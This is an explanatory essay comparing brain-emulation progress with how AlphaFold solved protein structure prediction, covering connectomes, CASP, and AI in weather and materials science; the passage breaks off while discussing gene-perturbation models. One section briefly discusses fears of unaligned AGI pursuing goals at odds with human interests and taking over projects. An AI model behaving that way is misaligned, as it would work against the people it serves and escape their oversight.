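# Could narrow scientific AI speed up brain emulation the way AlphaFold sped up structural biology?

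## What is brain emulation, and why look to AlphaFold for help?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. Researchers would record a brain's activity, map its neurons (nerve cells) and the synapses that carry signals between them, and use those measurements to build a model that produces the same behaviour through the same internal steps. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew up a roadmap for it in 2008. No one has yet built such a model of any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons.

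AlphaFold is an AI model from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020, its second version was tested in a contest on proteins whose shapes the organisers had kept hidden. Its predictions were so accurate that many biologists considered a fifty-year-old problem largely solved. AlphaFold is a narrow AI, meaning a model trained for one task, with no goals or planning outside it. Some researchers hope that similar models could make brain emulation possible sooner than neuroscience could without them.

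### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation, though people often use the words interchangeably. Given the same inputs and starting conditions as the real system, a simulation matches the system's outputs by any internal process. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics as the real system, at a chosen level of biological detail.

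Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and may imitate both convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory, or report that there was none. The diary model fails because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain, and more training on the same pages won't supply what is missing.

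Experts disagree widely about what level of biological detail an emulation needs. A modeller might treat each neuron as a simple unit that fires when its input passes a threshold, or divide it into compartments and track the ion channels in each. Experts also disagree about whether an emulation needs glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, or the diffusion of signalling molecules between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues think only modelling and experiment can settle these questions.

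In the meantime they place models on seven scales: accuracy of the wiring, share of the neurons, variety of cell types, plasticity (how connections change with experience), detail within each neuron, neuromodulation (chemical signals that alter how whole circuits respond), and resolution in time. A network with random connections and one type of neuron ranks lowest. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons, and they define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that has enough of these properties to count as an emulation. A model can meet that definition and still predict the animal badly, and the field has no agreed test for how good an emulation is.

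Usage is looser outside the report. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the project behind the report, says that large language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. In a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, he calls them brain simulators "in a sense". The second usage fits the report's definition better, since that definition requires only that a simulation produce the right outputs.

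### The stages

An emulation project has roughly seven stages, each with its own raw material and product.

1. Recording: researchers take a living animal, watch its neurons through a microscope or with electrodes, and come away with a record of which cells were active and when.
2. Preserving and scanning: the brain, now dead and chemically fixed, goes in, and a vast stack of images comes out, often of slices only tens of nanometres thick.
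3. Tracing: software takes the images and decides which points belong to which neuron (segmentation), people correct its mistakes (proofreading), and the product is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their synapses.
4. Assigning properties: the connectome and any molecular labels go in, and out comes a description of each cell's type and each synapse's chemistry and likely strength.
5. Fitting: modellers take the annotated map and the recordings from the first stage, adjust the unknown numbers in their equations until the model neurons behave like the recorded ones, and end with a model that has all its parameters set.
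6. Running: the fitted model receives sensory input, ideally from a simulated body in a simulated world, and produces neural activity and movement.
7. Checking: researchers compare that activity and movement with measurements they kept out of the fitting, and get a list of discrepancies that tells them which earlier stage to go back to.

The order is partly fixed because scanning at the resolution of synapses destroys the brain. Anyone who wants paired data (activity and wiring from the same individual) has to finish recording first. If researchers find a gap in the recordings at the fitting stage, they have to start again with another animal.

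### Where things stand in late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed five species in September 2025. Some of their entries have already aged.

The worm *C. elegans* has the best-mapped nervous system, with about ten connectomes from different individuals. Its neural activity has been harder to record. The best recordings cover roughly half of the neurons, and Schons attributes much of the difficulty to the worm's wriggling. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail inside a virtual body and reproduces a zigzag crawl towards a chemical. It doesn't reproduce the rest of what the worm does, including learning and sleep.

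Researchers now have a draft map of the larval zebrafish's whole-brain wiring, with about 140,000 neurons. *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project of the Janelia Research Campus with Harvard and Google, recorded brain activity in one six-day-old fish while it behaved, then sliced and imaged the same fish so that the activity and wiring could be matched cell by cell. The team calls the draft the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate. It isn't finished, and the proofreading will take about 35 person-years. As of the 2025 review, models of the fish mostly covered single circuits.

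Work on the fruit fly is further along. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Two maps published in 2026 add the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. One, from a female, has about 160,000 neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. The other is from a male. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, and the project's page, Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, describes it as fully proofread. Researchers have also built simplified models of the entire fly brain, one of which now controls a virtual body.

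No complete connectome exists for the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. The largest densely traced piece in the 2025 review is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports a much larger simulation, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Because there was no full map to copy, its builders had to infer most of the wiring from databases of cell types and of connections between regions.

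The gap between a simulation's size and its fidelity is widest for the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China simulated that number on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of real speed, for about five minutes of brain time. According to Schons, the group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't resolve individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The largest piece of human brain whose wiring has been imaged at synaptic resolution is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully proofread 104 of its neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a new effort that would train a model on five years of data still to be collected, and notes doubts about the effort's usefulness and feasibility.

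### The fly in the video

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. It released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Much of the press took this to mean that brain emulation had arrived.

The brain model in the video comes from earlier academic work, and each of its neurons is very simple. It adds up incoming current, leaks some of it away, fires when the total passes a threshold, and resets. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what the modellers measured from what they assumed. The map showed which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. A second machine-learning model predicted from the images which chemical each synapse releases, and hence whether it excites or inhibits. For everything else (thresholds,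 time constants, membrane resistance), the modellers gave every neuron the same values, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the rest of the system and its limitations. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world switch on the matching sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and the program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands down to the body. A real fly has over a thousand of these command neurons. The company chose by hand how strongly each one the program reads should affect movements such as turning. A separate controller, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, then moves the legs. Vision is connected but has little effect on what the virtual fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

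By the definitions above, this is a hybrid of emulation and simulation. When simulated sugar sets off activity through the mapped wiring and the feeding neurons fire, the model arguably reproduces causes. When the fly walks, its movements come from a model trained to imitate walking, so that part is a simulation. The company itself warns that the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce the fly's full behaviour, and the essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* rejects the "upload" label outright. Both are right, because someone watching the video can't tell which movements came from the fly's brain and which from the engineers.

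The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon next plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That is hard to believe, because Schons, an optimist about the field, thinks mapping the mouse brain alone would take about five. The Allen Institute's article estimates three to eight years for full emulations of the fish and the fly, and "a few decades" for a human.

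### Why some people are in a hurry

Neuroscientists want an emulated brain on which they can run any experiment they like, and clinicians want one on which to test treatments before trying them on patients. These and most other reasons for wanting an emulation could wait a few decades, but one is time-sensitive.

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought about thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss whether emulation could make advanced AI less dangerous. Many of them worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and especially about unaligned AGI, which would pursue goals at odds with human interests. The argument was that an emulated human would share human values because it copies a human brain. If such minds existed by the time AGI arrived, or soon enough after,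 the risk might be lower, so it could make sense to speed up emulation.

The workshop's organisers listed three conditions for this to work: AGI must not come too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and speeding it up must not create dangers of its own. They took the last condition seriously because learning about brains might help people build AGI faster without making it safer. The participants reached no consensus on this risk.

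The first two conditions depend on each other. If human emulation is decades away, the plan works only if AGI is also decades away or if something drastically shortens the wait. Some of the speakers thought the wait would be shortened. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome argued that transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, might learn the brain's "structural language" as they had learned English, and he spoke of uploading a human within five years. More than three years later, no one has emulated a worm. Schons came to the subject through the same worry about AI, but writes that the speed of AI development has since made him less sure that emulation is an answer.

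Narrow AI appeals to anyone who still holds the hope. A general AI might do the neuroscience faster than any specialised tool, but the system they fear would already exist. A model that only traces neurons, or only predicts the strength of a synapse, has no aims of its own and can't take over the project. Narrow AI doesn't remove the organisers' other worry, because a discovery about how brains learn is just as useful to an AGI laboratory whichever tool was used to make it.

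It is harder to say whether such tools could shorten the work enough. AlphaFold used one kind of data, a protein's sequence, to predict one kind of result, its shape. Tracing a neuron through a stack of images is a somewhat similar task, but keeping a living worm still under a microscope and deciding what would count as a faithful copy of a fly are not. Could a single specialized model solve brain emulation, or is it a series of different problems that would each need their own AlphaFold?

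## How did AlphaFold solve protein structure prediction?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. A gene sets their order. The chain usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed, by letting unfolded proteins refold, that the order of the amino acids is enough to determine the shape, with some exceptions. So a computer should be able to work out the shape from the order.

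Biologists wanted a program that could do this because sequences are cheap and shapes are expensive. Databases hold billions of protein sequences. Finding a single shape in the laboratory, often by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, can take months or years. The first one, of a protein from sperm whale muscle, took more than two decades, according to McDonough (2024), in *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*

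AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and outputs the three-dimensional coordinates of every atom except the hydrogens. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in full. The program also uses the sequences of related proteins from other organisms and, where available, the known shapes of a few relatives. Some people objected that this isn't really prediction from a sequence, an objection that *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) calls semantic. That is right for most natural proteins, since anyone can look up their relatives, but the reliance on relatives matters for mutations, as described below.

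AlphaFold 2 relies mostly on the record that evolution has left in protein sequences. The more obvious approach is to simulate the physics, calculating the forces between the atoms and letting the virtual chain move until it settles. But a chain could take a vast number of shapes. Hassabis (2024), in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, gives an estimate of 10^300 for a typical protein. Real proteins don't try them all, and many fold within milliseconds, but simulating even those milliseconds atom by atom takes enormous computing power. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) notes that such simulations had folded only small proteins, of 10 to 80 amino acids.

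### Why positions that mutate together tend to touch

Suppose two amino acids sit far apart on the chain but press against each other once it has folded. If a mutation replaces one with a bulkier amino acid, the two no longer fit and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that replaces the partner with a smaller one can repair the damage. Over millions of years, organisms with a working combination tend to survive. If a biologist lines up the same protein from hundreds of species, one per row, the columns for those two positions will tend to change together.

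Since the 1990s, researchers had hoped to predict which positions in a protein touch by finding positions that change together, but for a long time this worked badly. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together even if they are far apart. Early methods analyzed one pair of positions at a time and couldn't separate real contacts from these indirect links. From around 2010, as Lupas and colleagues recount, new methods fitted all the pairs at once, which filtered out many of the false contacts. Later, neural networks got more out of the same data by predicting how far apart two positions were, not just whether they touched.

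The first AlphaFold, in 2018, belonged to this line of work. It predicted a map of distances and then adjusted a model of the chain to fit the map. AlphaFold 2 is a different program that takes in the aligned sequences themselves, and training determines which patterns in them matter. Earlier methods had reduced the alignment to a table of correlations before passing it to the neural network.

Each prediction therefore starts with standard software searching several databases for relatives of the target protein. The team built one of these databases for the purpose. It covers about 2.2 billion sequences, many of them from DNA that researchers had collected in soil and seawater without knowing which organism it came from. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply when the search finds fewer than about 30 relatives, and that having more than about 100 adds little. They suspect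 that the network needs the relatives to find roughly the right shape but can refine the details without them.

### Inside the network

AlphaFold 2 keeps its working information in two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has a row and a column for each position, so each cell represents a pair of positions. The cell holds a list of numbers describing how the two positions relate, including how far apart they probably are.

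The first half of the network, called the Evoformer, consists of 48 successive blocks, each of which revises both tables. The blocks do this largely through attention, a technique from language models. For each item in a table, the network calculates how much weight to give every other item, then blends in their information. Information about position 240 can therefore directly affect position 12. This suits proteins, because amino acids at opposite ends of a chain often end up side by side. Earlier programs had borrowed image-recognition networks, which work mainly with near neighbours.

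Each block also passes information between the tables. To update a pair of positions, the network combines the alignment's information about each position and sums the result over all the sequences, which amounts to a learned measure of how the two vary together. The pair table in turn influences how heavily the network weights each position in the alignment when it updates another. An early guess that two positions touch can therefore change how the network processes the sequences, which can then strengthen or weaken the guess.

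The Evoformer also uses the fact that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. If positions 10 and 50 are 6 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and positions 50 and 90 are 7 apart, then positions 10 and 90 can't be more than 13 apart. No physical object can have distances that break this rule. So the network revises its information about each pair of positions using the other two sides of the triangles that pair belongs to. This doesn't guarantee that the predicted distances will obey the rule exactly, but it makes it easier for the network to learn to produce consistent ones.

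The second half, the structure module, converts the tables into a 3D shape. It treats each amino acid's section of the chain's backbone as a small rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point with the same orientation. The module then moves and rotates them over several rounds, taking the positions of the others into account. It doesn't keep the chain connected during these rounds, so all the pieces can adjust at once without dragging the rest of the chain along. Training penalises broken links, and a conventional physics program repairs any that remain at the end. According to Jumper and colleagues, this final step removes physically impossible details but doesn't make the prediction measurably more accurate.

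To train all this, the team needed a single number for how wrong a predicted shape is. They called theirs the frame-aligned point error. Take one amino acid, and lay the predicted protein over the real one so that this amino acid matches in both position and orientation. Measure how far each atom is from its true place. Then do the same from the viewpoint of every other amino acid, and average. In outline:

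error = average over all k and i of min(c, |x_ik − y_ik|)

Here x_ik is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, y_ik is its true position from the same viewpoint, and c is a cap that stops a few wildly misplaced atoms from dominating the average.

Scoring a predicted structure from the viewpoint of individual amino acids distinguishes a protein from its mirror image. The two have exactly the same distances between their atoms, so a score that used only distances would rate them equally, although cells make only one of them. Seen from a particular amino acid, the mirror image's atoms lie on the wrong side, so the error is large.

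Every step from the alignment to the final coordinates is differentiable, so the training software can calculate how a small change to any parameter would change the final error, and adjust the whole network together. Earlier programs predicted distances with one component and built the shape with another, and the distances often contradicted each other. Bouatta and colleagues consider joint training one of the main reasons for AlphaFold 2's success, though when the DeepMind team removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that many parts contributed.

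The network also feeds its output back in as input and runs again, which the team calls recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks give 192 intermediate stages, and the team trained extra modules to show the predicted shape at each one. The right structure for LmrP, a bacterial transporter, appeared within the first few blocks, but the network kept rearranging pieces of ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, almost to the end.

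Finally, AlphaFold 2 estimates its own accuracy. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which predicts how well the local distances will agree with an experiment. The team checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were released after the training data cutoff and found a correlation of 0.76 with real accuracy. So a biologist can tell reasonably well which parts of a prediction to rely on.

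### What it learned from

The known shapes came from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that opened in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory with seven structures. Depositing was voluntary at first. By the early 1990s, most relevant journals required researchers to deposit a new structure's coordinates as a condition of publication, and funders had begun to ask for the same. Without that rule, many of the results would have stayed in laboratories' own files.

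Hassabis says the Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind began using it, and Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* cites an estimate that recreating it would cost $15 billion. AlphaFold 2 trained on fewer structures because the team left out everything released after 30 April 2018. Many entries show the same protein or a close relative, so the team gave large protein families a smaller share of the training samples than their share of the archive.

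Training was quick compared with the decades of laboratory work. The network saw about ten million samples, mostly stretches of 256 amino acids. On 128 processor cores, the first training stage took about a week and the second about four days. Alongside the main task, the team hid some of the letters in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in. This encouraged it to learn how positions vary together without anyone specifying a formula.

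The Protein Data Bank covers only a small fraction of known proteins, so the team used the network to produce more examples. A trained version predicted shapes for about 356,000 sequences with no known structure. The team kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the samples from those predictions and one-quarter from the data bank. They also cropped the proteins and thinned out the alignments, so that the new network had to predict the same structures from less information.

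AlphaFold could improve by learning from its own predictions because the first version was already good and its confidence score let the team discard many of its mistakes. Jumper and colleagues report that training on laboratory structures alone was enough for high accuracy, and that adding the network's own predictions raised it considerably. A poor predictor, or one without a reliable confidence score, would have filled the new training set with errors.

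### The blind test

In the early 1990s several groups claimed rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did much worse when other people used them. Some of the groups had been "predicting" structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up a contest to test the methods, called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which is held every two years.

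CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, and haven't made public. They send out only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to reply, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing which team sent which. In CASP14, the 2020 round, 97 research groups took part with 215 methods (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

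CASP's main measure is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. The assessors lay the prediction over the real structure and look at one carbon atom per amino acid. They count what percentage of these atoms fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true places, and take the average:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8)/4

If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and 98% within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 98)/4 = 82.5. The score is the same whether the remaining 2% are off by 9 ångströms or 90, so one loose end of the chain can't ruin the score of an otherwise good model, as it could with an ordinary average error.

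Random guessing scores about 20. At 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above 80, more and more of the details are correct too. Moult treats 90 as roughly equivalent to a laboratory result, while Lupas and colleagues set that threshold at 95. A score of 100 is unrealistic because laboratory structures also contain errors.

Scores more or less stopped improving after the 2002 round and began to rise again only around 2016. The first AlphaFold came top in 2018 with a median score of 68.5, and AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 in 2020.

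On the hardest proteins, those with no detectable relative of known shape, its median score was 87. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reports that this put it 25 points ahead of the next team, compared with a lead of about six in 2018. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the runner-up. These error figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of each protein, and DeepMind's error with everything included was about 1.6 ångströms. Another group did better on only four of the 96 units that the assessors scored.

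In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) admits that he hadn't expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. At a meeting in August 2020, when the assessors knew the team only as group 427, one of them remarked that it had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data for a membrane protein but had failed for almost ten years to determine its structure. No one knew the structure, so it couldn't have been leaked, and group 427's prediction was accurate enough to solve it from the old data.

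DeepMind entered CASP14 as a team rather than as an automatic server, and its researchers intervened by hand on only a few difficult proteins. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe these cases in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* and report that a later version does equally well without help. The accuracy also did not depend on the contest's choice of proteins. On 3,144 newer chains without a close match in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, again leaving out the worst 5%.

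In 2020 no refinement method came close to the accuracy of the structures that AlphaFold 2 predicted directly. CASP had added a category for refining models in 2008 because its organisers shared a common belief that learning from known proteins could improve predictions only up to a point, and that the remaining improvement would need detailed physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that this belief was probably wrong.

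DeepMind has since used the program to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known, and has made the predictions free to use. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the team, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who works on closely related problems.

### What is still unsolved

Moult declared the structure problem solved for single protein chains, and AlQuraishi agreed. People use "protein folding" for several problems, and AlphaFold 2 solved one of them, which is predicting the shape of an ordinary protein that has a stable one.

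AlphaFold 2 works from an alignment of related proteins, and a mutation that changes one letter in one of them barely changes the alignment. Bouatta and colleagues therefore expected the program to miss changes in shape caused by a single mutation, which are often the ones doctors care about. But in the 2022 round of CASP, several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would make parts of two protein molecules swap places, even though no one had seen that arrangement before.

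Other proteins have no single shape. Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding* reports that around 30% of human proteins are disordered and another 20% contain long disordered stretches. AlphaFold 2 tends to give such regions low confidence scores. These scores are a useful warning, but they don't show which shapes a region takes on or how often.

AlphaFold has trouble with proteins that change shape, even those that fold well. The bacterial transporter LmrP works by switching between a form that opens inwards and one that opens outwards. During CASP14, the DeepMind team noticed that all five of AlphaFold's predictions for LmrP were nearly identical. They tried giving the program only the known structures of related proteins in the other form, but this had little effect. It produced the second form only after they removed the alignment and then put back 30 of its more than 5,000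 sequences.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, goes beyond single chains to predict how proteins fit together with each other, with DNA and RNA, and with small molecules such as drugs. The most recent CASP with published results, held in 2024, gives some idea of how well this works. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reviews that round. CASP runs every two years, so the next round is due in 2026.

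Predictions for single proteins have little room left to improve. Their scores have barely risen since 2020, probably because the remaining differences between predicted and measured structures come from the laboratory measurements. Predictions for complexes of several proteins improved greatly between 2020 and 2022 and then levelled off. The best ones get roughly 80% of the contacts between the parts right. Antibodies bound to their targets are harder to predict because the two don't share an evolutionary history that would leave matching mutations. Even the best group did poorly on three of the eight such cases.

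AlphaFold 3 predicted where small molecules sit on proteins better than every team that entered. About half of its predictions were good enough for a chemist to use, although the test favoured it because most of the target proteins were well-studied. Predictions of how strongly a molecule binds were much less accurate. The best methods ranked the molecules only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.42 where 1 would be a perfect ranking, and they did no better when the organisers gave them the true structures, which show exactly where each molecule sits.

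Structure prediction is even further behind for RNA, a molecule that cells use to carry and regulate genetic information. When there was no related structure to copy, almost all the predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of examples. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

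Current methods also mostly fail to predict the structures of proteins and other molecules that change shape. Of ten targets with more than one form, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one yielded an accurate structure of a form that no one had seen before. The organisers also asked entrants to predict the full range of positions of a short, flexible link between two parts of a protein. None of the 35 entries came close to matching both types of laboratory measurement used to check them.

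We also lack a detailed explanation of how a protein folds from a loose chain into its final shape, and AlphaFold was never meant to provide one. The 192 intermediate stages inside AlphaFold 2 are steps in a calculation, and there is no reason to think that a real protein goes through them. The network may still have learned something about physics. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022) found that it can identify the most accurate of several candidate shapes without any related sequences, so it must have learned something about what a plausible protein looks like, but this doesn't explain how the chain reaches that shape.

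AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without reproducing the steps by which it folds, so in the terms used earlier for brains, it is a simulation of folding, not an emulation. This isn't a drawback for most biologists, who only want the final shape, but it is for anyone studying diseases such as Alzheimer's, in which proteins fold wrongly and clump together. It would be a more basic problem for a brain emulation, which has to get the steps in between right as well.

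## What conditions did AlphaFold need, and have other sciences met them?

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis gave three features that make a problem suitable for AI: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function (a number for the program to improve), and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He had in mind both AlphaFold and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

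His list is a good start, but AI can still fail on a problem that has all three features. For example, a protein that never settles into one shape has as many possible shapes as any other, but AlphaFold can't solve it. The history of AlphaFold suggests five more conditions, for a total of eight.

1. A massive search space. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so no computer can try them all. This is a reason to want AI more than a reason to expect it to succeed. With only a thousand possibilities, an ordinary program could check each one.

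2. A clear objective. Training needs a number for how wrong an answer is, and it helps to know how good is good enough. Hassabis puts the threshold for protein structures at an average error below 1 ångström, because laboratories have little use for anything worse.

3. Plentiful data, or an accurate and efficient simulator. AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go are a perfect simulator that costs almost nothing to run. Physics simulations of folding were far too slow for that, so AlphaFold needed the Protein Data Bank.

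4. One well-defined map from input to output. The input has to contain enough information to determine the output, and there has to be a single right answer. Anfinsen had shown that this holds for most proteins. Where it doesn't, more training won't help. Some disordered proteins never take on an ordered structure under any conditions, as Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* points out, so there is nothing for AlphaFold to find.

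5. An output that people can check. A program can score perfectly against the wrong target, so someone has to be able to measure the real thing independently. For proteins, X-ray crystallography does this.

6. A blind test. Hidden answers, like those in CASP, stop cheating, and they also catch honest researchers who have tuned a method to its test without noticing.

7. Data recorded to one standard. A set of coordinates in the Protein Data Bank means the same thing whichever laboratory deposited it. A network that learns from incompatible measurements may learn to tell the laboratories apart instead of learning the biology.

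8. A restricted domain. In standard simplified models, finding the best fold for an arbitrary chain is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. AlphaFold never had to. Evolution kept sequences that fold reliably and discarded most of the rest, and natural proteins belong to a few thousand families of folds. A network that has seen examples from most of these families can usually rely on a resemblance to something familiar.

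Some accounts put more weight on how a field organises itself. Ewan Birney's essay *AlphaFold* credits talent, open data and a well-run competition. The linguist Mark Liberman calls the general approach the common task method. As Renaissance Philanthropy describes it, a field defines a task mathematically, publishes good data in a ready-to-use format, agrees on how to score results, and ranks everyone on a public leaderboard. The synthetic biologist Erika DeBenedictis would add the ability to generate new data on demand, which makes it harder to overfit a fixed test.

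The statistician David Donoho has argued that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that systematically used contests with a shared task and score. This may overstate the effect of the contests, because a field can only agree on a task and a score if its problem is already fairly well defined, and that may explain the successes just as much. CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, ran for many years before AlphaFold, and Hassabis notes that the field had made little progress for a decade before the first version entered.

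### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is probably the closest thing to a second AlphaFold. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, on a global grid with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then feeds each prediction back in to make the next one. Forty steps produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip.

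The team compared GraphCast with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main physics-based forecast, which is widely regarded as the best in the world. They scored both on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead, and GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of them. The European Centre has run its own AI model alongside the physics-based one since 2025.

GraphCast learned from 39 years of a record called ERA5. To make ERA5, the European Centre used a single physics-based model to combine decades of measurements from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations into an hourly picture of the whole atmosphere. The instruments had never followed one standard, and the Centre could impose one afterwards only because meteorologists already had a good physical model of the atmosphere. GraphCast makes forecasts without a physical model, but it learned from data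 that one helped to produce.

Weather forecasting meets most of the other conditions easily. The present state of the atmosphere largely determines the next several days, and forecasters can run a blind test whenever they want by predicting weather that hasn't happened yet. Forecasting doesn't involve a search through combinations, which suggests that a massive search space isn't essential.

Weather patterns also tend to recur, and AI forecasts are less accurate when they don't. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed all the strong tropical cyclones from the training data of another model, FourCastNet. The retrained model underestimated the strongest storms. When they removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still forecast them there, because the data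 included similar storms from elsewhere.

### New materials

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) explains the method. A program proposes candidates, for instance by swapping elements in known crystals, and the network estimates each one's energy. A crystal tends to break down into other compounds if a mixture of them, made from the same elements, has less energy. The team checked the promising candidates with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation, added the results to the training data, and repeated the cycle. The final list of stable materials included about 381,000 of the structures, and other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

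Crystal prediction meets all three of Hassabis's conditions. There are vast numbers of possible crystals, energy is a clear objective, and the quantum calculation is a reasonably accurate simulator. But chemists were much less impressed by the results than biologists had been by AlphaFold. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, reviewed the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

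The quantum calculation also describes idealised crystals, in which every atom has a fixed place. In many real crystals, two similar metals share the same sites at random. A related project used a robotic laboratory to make compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable, and reported dozens of new ones. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. Many were probably known compounds in which the metals share sites at random.

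So the weak point was checking the predictions. A simulator can test a million structures quickly, but its errors go into both the training data and the score, and someone still has to make the material to find out whether a prediction is right. Stability was also a poor stand-in for what chemists wanted, which was a better battery or magnet. AlphaFold has a milder version of this problem. Chemistry World notes that finding a protein's structure is very rarely what holds up a drug project, and that drugs mostly fail in trials because their developers picked the wrong target or the drug had unexpected effects.

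### How cells respond to genetic changes

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, but a liver cell and a neuron use them differently. Biologists can measure how active each gene is by counting its RNA copies in the cell. They can also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn one gene up or down and see how the activity of the others changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Many groups would like a "virtual cell" that predicts the results instead.

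Several laboratories have built foundation models to predict the effects of gene perturbations. These are large networks that learn from millions of cells and then adapt to particular tasks. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these models and two other deep learning models.

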